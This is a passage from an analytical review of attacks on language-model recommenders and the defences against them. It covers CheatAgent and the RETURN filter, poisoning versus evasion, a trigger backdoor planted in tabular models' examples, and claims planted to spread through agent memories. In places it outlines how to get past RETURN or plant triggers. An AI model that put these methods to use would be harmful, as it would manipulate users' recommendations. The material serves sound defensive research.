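With sequential numbering, RETURN restores about half of the performance lost to the attack on each dataset. On MovieLens-1M, hits rise from 390 to 836, compared with 1,278 before the attack. The Taobao result is still 21% below clean performance, though Ning and colleagues describe it as nearly reaching that level. With random numbering, LastFM ends slightly above its clean score, but on too few hits to mean much. The next best result is on MovieLens-1M with random numbering, where RETURN restores 80% of the loss. It is not obvious why, since the counts are the same however the operator numbers the items.

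RETURN also works against other attacks. On LastFM it raised hits from 7 to 27 against PA, the simpler language-model attack that did more damage there than CheatAgent. When CheatAgent made five insertions instead of three, RETURN raised hits only from 13 to 23. A defence that cleans three or four items will usually miss at least one of five. RETURN also raised TALLRec's AUC under attack.

Ning and colleagues removed parts of RETURN to see which ones matter. When they replaced the real counts with random ones, H@5 on MovieLens-1M was 0.0747, so the real counts account for most of the improvement there. On Taobao, H@5 with random counts was 0.1008, which retained more than half of the full improvement.

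Replacing items instead of deleting them helped a lot on MovieLens-1M (0.1384 against 0.1093) but made almost no difference on Taobao (0.1124 against 0.1122). Ning and colleagues argue that deletion hurts most when people have short histories, so one would expect the larger gain on Taobao, where histories are shortest.

### Simpler filters

Several standard defences for language models did nothing or made things worse. The table gives H@5 under attack, with sequential numbering.

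| Defence | MovieLens-1M | Taobao |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0646 | 0.0863 |
| Retokenise the prompt | 0.0093 | 0.0016 |
| Add five other users' histories as examples | 0.0546 | 0.0557 |
| Tell the recommender to filter out noise | 0.0624 | 0.0867 |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 0.0627 | 0.0811 |
| Delete random items ten times and vote | 0.0924 | 0.0855 |
| Delete three random items | 0.0969 | 0.0886 |
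| Delete the three items with the highest perplexity | 0.1303 | 0.0935 |
| RETURN without the vote | 0.1185 | 0.1006 |
| RETURN | 0.1384 | 0.1124 |

Retokenising splits words into different pieces than usual, which can break up a carefully chosen string. P5 normally receives item_7391 with the digits split into "73" and "91". If retokenising splits them into "7", "39" and "1", P5 hasn't been trained to link those pieces to the same film, so the defence does far more damage than the attack.

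Paraphrasing fails for a related reason, which is that the language model rewriting the prompt has no information about what the item numbers mean and so cannot tell which ones to drop. Telling P5 to ignore noise also fails, which fits the earlier finding that it is insensitive to the word "not". A modern general-purpose model might follow such an instruction much better, particularly if the prompt listed item titles.

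Deleting three random items worked surprisingly well on MovieLens-1M, recovering 195 of the 888 lost hits. If the prompt listed all 165 or so films in an average history, three random deletions would remove a false one for only about 5% of users. With 25 genuine films in the prompt, they would do so for about 30%. So either the prompts are short, as CheatAgent's query count also suggested, or the attack is fragile enough that deleting a genuine film can disrupt it.

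The perplexity filter is the strongest alternative to RETURN. Perplexity measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, and the filter deletes the three items with the highest perplexity. On MovieLens-1M, the filter beats the version of RETURN that has no vote, so RETURN's lead there may come from the voting rather than from how it finds false items. Ning and colleagues did not try the perplexity filter with a vote. The filter does have an advantage, because it deletes exactly as many items as the attacker inserted, a number a real operator would not know. RETURN is clearly better on Taobao, and on MovieLens-1M with random numbering (0.0929 against 0.0626).

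### The cost to everyone else

RETURN makes recommendations less accurate for users whose histories are clean, though Ning and colleagues write that it has "little impact" on them. On MovieLens-1M with sequential numbering, it cuts those users' H@5 from 0.2116 to 0.1675, a drop of 21%, which means 266 fewer people have the right film in their top five. With random numbering, the drop is 11% on MovieLens-1M and 25% on Taobao. On LastFM with sequential numbering, only three fewer people have the right item in their top five.

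They also report that 87% of recommended items are the same with and without RETURN, but this is the pooled measure of overlap, so some individual lists could have changed much more.

The cost arises because RETURN always cleans several items and never concludes that a history is fine as it is. An operator who doesn't know which users are under attack has to run it for everybody. If a share p of users are under attack, switching RETURN on changes the average H@5 on MovieLens-1M by

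0.0738 × p − 0.0441 × (1 − p)

where 0.0738 is the gain for an attacked user and 0.0441 is the loss for a clean one. The result is positive only if p is above 37%. With random numbering the threshold is 18%, and on LastFM with sequential numbering it is also about 18%. An operator would need to expect a very large attack, or care much more about attacked users than about the rest.

RETURN's trade-off is worse for stray clicks. Adding three random items to every user's history reduced P5's hits on MovieLens-1M by only 39. Removing them all could therefore recover about 39 hits, while RETURN reduces hits by 266 when no items have been inserted. Ning and colleagues give clickbait as a motivation for RETURN, but clickbait would not justify using RETURN on this dataset if it does no more harm than random items.

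The clean-user result for Taobao with sequential numbering is probably a reporting error. All four scores are identical to those from a test in which users were under attack and RETURN ran without its vote. One row was most likely copied over the other, so RETURN's true effect on clean users in that setting is unknown.

In the same row, clean users also seem to get worse recommendations than attacked users once RETURN is on (0.1006 against 0.1124). This difference could be real, and the results with random numbering show the same pattern. An average Taobao history has about seven genuine items, so when RETURN cleans three or four of them, it rewrites about half the history. An attacked user has ten items, three of them false, and if RETURN picks the false ones, it leaves all seven genuine items alone.

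New products are another problem. A product that went on sale yesterday has no counts, so RETURN would give it a score of zero and delete it if it was among the items picked for cleaning. RETURN therefore needs a lot of data. When Ning and colleagues deleted 15% of the items from the histories behind the LastFM counts, RETURN managed only 18 hits, against 29 with the full data and 15 with no defence. (The scores for deleting 30% are identical to those for 15%, which may be another copying error.)

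RETURN would do less damage to clean histories if it cleaned only items that scored below a fixed threshold. Ning and colleagues avoided a threshold so that the defence could handle any number of insertions. A version that left most clean histories unchanged seems worth testing, even if it caught fewer attacks.

### An attacker who knows about the filter

These tests all show how RETURN handles an attack that doesn't take it into account. CheatAgent chose its insertions by querying P5 with no filter in front of it, and RETURN then cleaned the result. The other two attacks in the RETURN paper, PA and random insertion, did not adapt to the defence either.

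CheatAgent could in principle attack P5 and RETURN together by sending its trial prompts through RETURN's filter. This would be harder than attacking P5 alone because RETURN cleans a random number of items, so the same trial can give different results. RETURN also takes a vote between ten lists, which doesn't naturally produce the probabilities that CheatAgent needs, and each trial would take ten runs of the recommender. How much protection this adds is unknown.

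An attacker may not need any trials, because RETURN's formula has a weakness. An item's score includes its links to every other item in the history, and some of those items may also be false. Suppose the attacker adds a tie and a suit side by side, making the history skirt, tie, suit, heels. Ties and suits have 25 pairings out of 100 at distance 1, skirts and heels have 15 at distance 3, and the other counts are as before or zero.

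| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Tie (false) | 0.26 |
| Suit (false) | 0.25 |
| Skirt | 0.16 |
| Heels | 0.15 |

The false items now support each other, and RETURN would start by replacing the heels. In a long history the genuine items would also support one another, but the false ones only need to rank above the lowest three or four to avoid replacement. However, the attacker has fewer items to choose from, so the insertions might do less damage.

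Zhang and colleagues similarly choose false items that people often pick together with the promoted item. In one test on MovieLens-1M, adding this preference on its own left the attack about as strong as before (0.819 against 0.817), so making the history look more natural may barely weaken the attack. Their evidence that the result is hard to detect is much weaker, consisting of one user's history altered once by their method and once by an older one. They criticise the older method for inserting the promoted film three times, but their own version inserts three different films twice each. People rate a film only once on MovieLens, so a check for duplicates would catch both.

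Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, trained an attack called CREAT to avoid suspicion. It swaps the promoted item into real users' histories, and its training penalises changes that move a history too far from the original, as measured inside the recommender. The penalty made the attack less effective, lowering the promoted item's hit ratio by 8% to 42% in four tests on conventional recommenders. Su and colleagues report that CREAT still beat the other attacks under the strongest defences they tried.

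An attacker could also tamper with the counts. Ning and colleagues added random false items, at rates of 15% and 30%, to the histories used to compute them, and RETURN did as well as before. But random errors are spread over thousands of pairs, and an attacker would concentrate on a few. A single fake account that buys a tie next to a skirt is enough to raise the tie's score above zero and keep RETURN from deleting it, though RETURN might still replace it.

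The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that defences based on known attack patterns often work poorly against data that language models produce, and calls for defences that keep adapting. A reasonable next test of RETURN would give the attacker the formula and the counts, and let it choose the most harmful items that score well.

### Checking the text of items

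*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) is a newer defence built to detect item titles and descriptions that a seller has altered to promote a product. A language model compares genuine and altered texts, learns which ones it got wrong, and rewrites its list of detection rules after every few mistakes. It caught 88% of altered texts for Amazon products and 68% for Yelp businesses, and wrongly flagged 3% and 1% of genuine texts, respectively. A perplexity detector caught at most 2% of altered texts.

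GuardAgent does not cover edited histories. It checks the text of one item at a time, and a false entry in a history can be an ordinary product with an honest title, such as a tie the shopper never wanted. Yang and colleagues exclude CheatAgent because it generally requires privileged access to the system. That is a fair objection to edits to the prompt template, but outsiders have altered real users' histories through forged requests.

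GuardAgent could still help with clickbait, since it starts with rules for detecting exaggerated claims and false urgency. If it flagged a misleading listing early enough, fewer people would click on it, and fewer false entries would reach their histories.

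## Whether the attack is poisoning, evasion or both

The standard distinction depends on which data the attacker can change. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call an attack exploratory (more commonly, evasion) if the attacker can change only test data, meaning the inputs to a finished model, and causative (more commonly, poisoning) if the attacker can also change training data. The scheme goes back to Barreno and colleagues in 2006, and many early examples involve spam filters.

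A spammer practises evasion by misspelling telltale words and adding harmless ones to get a message past a filter, which still works as before on everyone else's mail. Poisoning involves feeding the filter mislabelled messages while it is still learning, so that it later makes mistakes on mail the spammer never touched.

With a recommender, the right name for a forged click depends on what the operator later does with it.

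### Two meanings of profile pollution

Papers on recommenders use "poisoning" and "evasion" loosely. Ning and colleagues call CheatAgent "an evasion attack method", but they write that RETURN cleans "poisoned user profiles". "Poisoned" probably means "tampered with" here, because they assume a well-trained model and look only at false entries added after training. In their tests, they altered the histories in the test set and left the training set clean.

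"Profile pollution" causes more confusion, because researchers use it for two different attacks. In their 2022 paper on replaced items, Yue and colleagues contrast it with data poisoning. A poisoner adds fake users to the training data, while a polluter alters a real user's history to change what a trained model recommends. Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the history through the model and computes the gradient of the loss for each item's vector. A large gradient means that a small change to the item would change the result a lot.
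2. The attacker picks the few items with the largest gradients and shifts their vectors in the direction that helps the attack.
3. A shifted vector matches no real item, so the attacker substitutes the item whose vector points most nearly the same way. The substitute must also be fairly similar to the original, to look less suspicious.

The model itself never changes. Yue and colleagues report that recommendations deteriorated significantly under both the untargeted and the targeted version.

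Su and colleagues cite that attack as a forerunner of their own, CREAT, but they define profile pollution as altering the histories that a model trains on. CREAT has no effect until the operator trains on the altered data. Its goal has two parts:

new model = the parameters that minimise the loss over the untouched and the altered histories together

exposure = the share of all users for whom the new model recommends the promoted item

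The attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose where in a user's history to swap in the promoted item. One reward is higher when the surrounding items are unlike the promoted item, so that the model learns to link it with unrelated tastes. Another is higher when those surrounding items are varied, so that the false links cover many tastes.

On MovieLens-1M, Su and colleagues altered 10% of the histories, with at most two swaps in each, then trained NARM, a conventional recommender that reads a history in order. The share of users with the promoted film in their top ten rose from 1.7% to 14.3%, or from 105 to about 862 of the 6,040 users. Only 604 users had altered histories, so at least 258 of the 862 had unaltered ones, and an attack on the query alone could not have reached them.

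The term "profile pollution" therefore means that the attacker changes a real user's records rather than a fake user's, but it doesn't specify when the change takes effect. By Biggio and Roli's definition, the 2022 attack is evasion and CREAT is poisoning.

### Four tests

Since the names are unreliable, it is better to ask what a particular edit does:

- What does it change?
- When does the effect appear?
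- Whom does it reach?
- Does undoing the edit end the effect?

In a clear case of evasion, the edit changes one query, works at once, affects the person who sent the query and stops working when someone removes it. In a clear case of poisoning, the edit changes the model's parameters, has no effect until training, can affect anyone and still has an effect after the false data is removed. The table applies the tests to five things that could happen to a prompt or a user history.

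| Edit | What changes | When | Whom it reaches | Does undoing it end the effect? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word added to one prompt | The query | At once | One user | Yes | Evasion |
| A false item in a stored history, model frozen | The query, every time | At once | One user | Yes | Evasion |
| The same item, after retraining | The model's parameters | After training | Possibly everyone | Not until the next training | Poisoning |
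| A false item in a history that serves as an example in other users' prompts | The examples beside the query | At once | Anyone whose prompt includes it | Yes | Mixed |
| A false item that a language model has summarised into a memory | Stored text | At the next update | One user, or others if memories interact | Not necessarily | Mixed |

Adding a word to a single prompt is the clearest case of evasion. If the attacker changed the template that the operator uses for everyone, the attack would affect every user, but wide reach alone does not make an attack poisoning. It would still be evasion because the operator could end the effect by restoring the old wording.

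A long-lasting effect does not by itself make an attack poisoning. A false item in a stored history affects every later request whose prompt includes it, but it does not change a frozen model's weights, and deleting the item ends the effect. In TALLRec, the effect can end even without deletion, because the prompt includes only the last ten films and the false one drops out after the user has watched ten more.

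All of CheatAgent's published results belong in the first two rows of the table, because the model was already trained and the false items and words appeared only in its input.

### What retraining would do

The argument that CheatAgent is also a poisoning attack has three premises: a user's history is both a query and a training record, a false entry stays in the log, and the operator later trains on that log. If all three hold, the model that serves everyone is trained on an edit meant to spoil one person's recommendations. This matters in practice only if training on the false entry does some harm.

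In the standard experiments on P5, a user's history is both query and training record, because the items that the model trains on also make up the query. This is less true of TALLRec, which Bao and colleagues trained on at most 256 examples. On a platform with 6,040 users, training on that scale would leave out at least about 96% of the histories. But an edited history in the sample would have more influence on the model, because the sample is so small.

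A forged click, or a click on a misleading listing, stays in the log and looks like any other click, whereas a word added to a prompt is never logged. RETURN would not remove such a click, because it cleans the history on its way to the recommender and leaves the training data unchanged. An operator who used only RETURN could therefore protect current recommendations but still train a later model on the false entries. Ning and colleagues suggest combining RETURN with a separate method for cleaning the training set.

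Ning and colleagues argue that poisoning does nothing unless the operator retrains the model, and that language models have too many parameters for frequent retraining to be feasible. They give no figures for what retraining would require, and the objection applies poorly to the systems they tested. P5 has at most 223 million parameters, and TALLRec's additional parameters can be trained on one consumer graphics card. An operator of P5 also has a strong reason to retrain, because P5 identifies products by number and has learned nothing about the numbers of products that went on sale after training.

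The attack also doesn't need frequent retraining. False entries can stay in the log for a year and take effect the first time the operator trains a model on that log. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose model such as GPT-5, which can recommend from item descriptions without training on the platform's data. If the operator never trains the model, a false entry can't poison its parameters.

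### Would the false entries do any harm in training?

One reason for doubt is that the false entries would be a small share of the data. MovieLens-1M has about a million ratings from 6,040 users. If CheatAgent added three films to every user's history, the 18,120 false entries would make up about 1.8% of the enlarged log. With only 60 victims, they would make up about 0.02%. Attacking fewer users weakens the attack as poisoning but doesn't reduce the harm it does to each victim as evasion.

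Dilution offers much less protection where histories are short. On Taobao, for example, three false items in every history would make up nearly a third of the log.

CREAT is evidence that changing a tiny share of the ratings can be enough to poison a recommender. It made at most 1,208 swaps on MovieLens-1M, or 0.12% of the ratings, but they all promoted one film. The average film has about 290 ratings, so 1,208 more would give it about five times as many. CheatAgent doesn't promote a particular film, and its 18,120 insertions would add only about five to each film's 290 if they were spread evenly over the catalogue. The effect could be larger if it inserted the same few films for many users.

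A second reason for doubt is that CheatAgent chooses its insertions for their effect on the current model, and the next model will have different parameters. The nearest evidence is a comparison by Su and colleagues. They took the 2022 attack by Yue and colleagues, which uses the gradients of an existing model, and put its substitutions into the training data. The table shows the share of users who had the promoted item in their top ten after training. BERT4Rec is another conventional recommender, and "random" means that the attacker mixed the promoted item with randomly chosen ones.

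| Dataset and recommender | No attack | Random | 2022 attack | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 1.7% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 1.3% | 5.6% | 9.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon Beauty, NARM | 0.3% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Amazon Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| MovieLens-20M, NARM | 2.2% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 30.4% |
| MovieLens-20M, BERT4Rec | 0.5% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 26.3% |

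The 2022 attack's substitutions still promoted the item after training in five of the six tests. But on MovieLens-20M they did worse than random filler, so choosing them for their effect on an existing model did not reliably help. Much of the effect probably comes from the promoted item appearing in more histories, since almost any recommender trained on those histories will suggest it more often. CheatAgent's insertions would not benefit from this, because the attack is untargeted.

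Training on the insertions could even make the next model harder to attack. Yue and colleagues used altered histories in this way as a defence, called adversarial training. The operator looks for the alteration x′ of each history x that does the most damage, and trains the model f to predict the true next item y anyway:

minimise over f: the average of [the maximum over x′ of L(f(x′), y)]

Yue and colleagues report that their two training-based defences reduced the effect of profile pollution by more than half on several datasets.

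An operator who unknowingly trains on a tampered log would do something similar to adversarial training, but would also train the model on false answers. Suppose a user watched films A, B and C, and an attacker inserted film X before C. The operator would train the model to predict C from A, B and X, which is useful practice at coping with a false entry. But the operator would also train it to predict X from A and B, which teaches it something untrue. In adversarial training, the operator knows the true answers and so never trains the model to predict X.

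It is unknown which of these lessons would matter more for P5 and TALLRec. For conventional recommenders, Su and colleagues found that every attack they tried reduced accuracy across all users, and that CREAT reduced it least. This suggests that the untrue lessons tend to matter more, although those attacks all promoted an item, which CheatAgent does not do.

A false entry might also do harm through P5's sequential numbering. Suppose the operator renumbers the items before retraining, and the first user's history begins with films 1001 and 1002. Between them, an attacker has inserted an obscure film that would otherwise first appear thousands of films later. The obscure film becomes 1002, and every film from there to its old place moves up by one. The obscure film now shares the piece "100" with this user's films in any user's prompt that mentions it. One such change would probably do little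 damage, since most neighbouring films stay neighbours. But deleting the false entry would not undo the change until the operator renumbered and retrained again.

An experiment that takes fairly little compute could settle most of this. Researchers would train P5 once on a clean log and once on a log with CheatAgent's insertions, then test each model on both clean and edited histories.

| | Clean history as query | Edited history as query |
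|---|---|---|
| **Model trained on clean log** | Normal accuracy | Evasion (CheatAgent's published result) |
| **Model trained on edited log** | Poisoning alone | Both together |

Ning and colleagues' tests fill only the top row. The bottom left cell would be the most informative to test, particularly for users whose histories are unedited in both logs. Comparing the edited log with one that has random insertions instead would show whether CheatAgent's choices matter after training or whether any false items would have the same effect.

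### A history as an example in someone else's prompt

A language model can also learn from its prompt. An operator can include a few other people's histories in the prompt, each with the item that person chose next, and the model may pick up the pattern without any change to its parameters. A false entry in one of these histories could then change what the model recommends to a different user.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) give this kind of attack its own category in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They study models that read a table of labelled examples and then label new rows. A context-time attack changes the examples, and a test-time attack changes the row that needs a label. Neither attack changes the model's weights.

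The models, whose weights were frozen, had to recognise malicious network traffic, and each had 2,000 labelled rows to learn from. In the strongest attack, the researchers changed ten of those rows (0.5%). They set a few of the measurements to an extreme value, which served as a trigger, and labelled the rows harmless. Then they put the same trigger into malicious rows and had the models label them. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 labelled 96% of these rows harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed.

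Weaker kinds of tampering did much less damage. When the attacker mislabelled malicious rows without adding a trigger, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate with 20% of the rows corrupted, while TabICL fell to 88%. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, accuracy did not systematically fall. Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of choosing the rows, so a better one might work.

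Network traffic is very different from film histories, and a trigger attack would be harder to arrange on a recommender. The attacker would have to edit the example histories so that the promoted film always followed a particular trigger film, and the attack would affect only users who had watched the trigger film. A very popular film would therefore make the best trigger, but genuine histories that contain it would weaken the false pattern.

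Under the four tests, this case is part poisoning and part evasion. It affects people whose own histories are clean, as poisoning does, but it takes effect at once and ends when the operator removes the example, as evasion does. How far it spreads depends on how the operator picks examples. If each of 6,040 prompts includes five histories chosen at random, each history appears in only five prompts on average, but if the operator puts the same five histories in every prompt, one false entry could affect everyone.

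The closest test on a recommender comes from Ning and colleagues, who compared RETURN with other defences, including one that adds five random users' histories to P5's prompt. Adding these histories made P5's recommendations worse on MovieLens-1M and Taobao. P5 evidently reacts to other people's histories, though perhaps only because such a prompt differs from the ones it was trained on. The added histories were clean, so the test does not show how far a false entry would spread.

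The distinction between context and query also makes the attack on TALLRec harder to classify. TALLRec's prompt lists films labelled as liked or disliked and asks about one more film. In Nassiri and colleagues' terms, the history is a set of labelled examples and the new film is the query. CheatAgent's insertions into that history would count as a context-time attack, even though Ning and colleagues call them evasion. The insertions still count as evasion under the four tests, because the examples all belong to one user and affect nobody else.

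### A history summarised into an agent's memory

Some newer recommenders keep a written description of each user's taste, called a memory, and have a language model revise it after each choice. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the revised memory becomes part of the next prompt. In some of these systems, items have memories too. When a user chooses an item, the language model uses the user's and item's memories to revise each other.

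In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how long a planted claim lasts in such a system. They used AgentCF, a recommender with memories for both users and items, to simulate 100 users choosing CDs and vinyl records. They added one artificial user for only the first of five rounds. Its memory contained four rare phrases, such as "unforgettable performances".

The phrases kept spreading after their source had gone. By the fifth round, at least one of them had appeared in the memories of 38% of the genuine users. Among users who had picked one up, 78% to 82% still had one in each later round the researchers checked, although the figure for the last of those rounds is based on an average of only two users. Without the artificial user, the phrases appeared at a rate of 2%.

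Hao and colleagues also checked whether each user's final memory agreed with the planted claim. About 15 of the 100 users' memories did, including 34% of those who shared an item with the artificial user, 26% of those one step further away and 7% of the rest. In a control run, the artificial user made the same choices without the claim in its memory, and no genuine user adopted the claim. The claim therefore spread through the memories and not merely because users had similar tastes.

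Of the five cases, this one fits the old categories worst. The effect continued after the source was removed, as it does in poisoning, but no parameter had changed. An operator could in principle find the claim and delete it without training anything. This would be tedious in practice, because the language model rewrites the memories in every round and may reword the claim.

An outsider could not plant phrases directly in a memory, so Hao and colleagues also built a more realistic attack, VirusCascade. The attacker rewrites a product's description and adds fake users, numbering 5% of the genuine ones. Each fake user chooses a few popular items and then the promoted product. Across six tests, the promoted product reached the top 20 for 38% of users on average, compared with 20% for the best rival attack in each test.

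These figures are less impressive than they look, because the system ranked only 100 candidates for each user. A random order would put the promoted item in the top 20 about 20% of the time, and Hao and colleagues don't report how often it got there without an attack. With 500 genuine users and only five fake ones, the average fell to 12%. The effect on AgentCF also weakened over 20 rounds after the attacker stopped, but did not disappear. A false claim in these memories can therefore outlast the attack, though genuine choices seem to weaken it.

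*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DrunkAgent, which changes only the description of the promoted item. Part of the new text makes the item more attractive, and part of it confuses the language model so that it fails to update the item's memory properly. DrunkAgent thus tries to stop later experience from correcting the item's memory, whereas VirusCascade needs the memory to absorb the attacker's claim. In Hao and colleagues' tests with CDs and vinyl, DrunkAgent got the promoted item into the top 20 for 38% of users on one system, but for only 1% and 3% on the other two.

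DrunkAgent and VirusCascade both edit an item's description, and neither changes a real user's history. The effect of a false history entry on these systems is still untested, but the mechanism gives some reason for concern. If a shopper's history contains a tie she never wanted, a language model that has to explain the purchase might write that she has become interested in formal menswear. That sentence would remain even if she deleted the tie from her history.

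Whether it stayed there would depend on how the operator updates the memory. If the language model writes a new summary from the full history each time, deleting the tie ends the effect at the next update, and the attack is ordinary evasion with a delay. If the model revises the previous summary, as AgentCF does, the false interest can remain and affect later revisions. The same question applies to the written taste profiles Spotify keeps for millions of listeners. An operator who revises old summaries could limit the damage by occasionally rebuilding them from the log, as long as someone has first removed the false entries.
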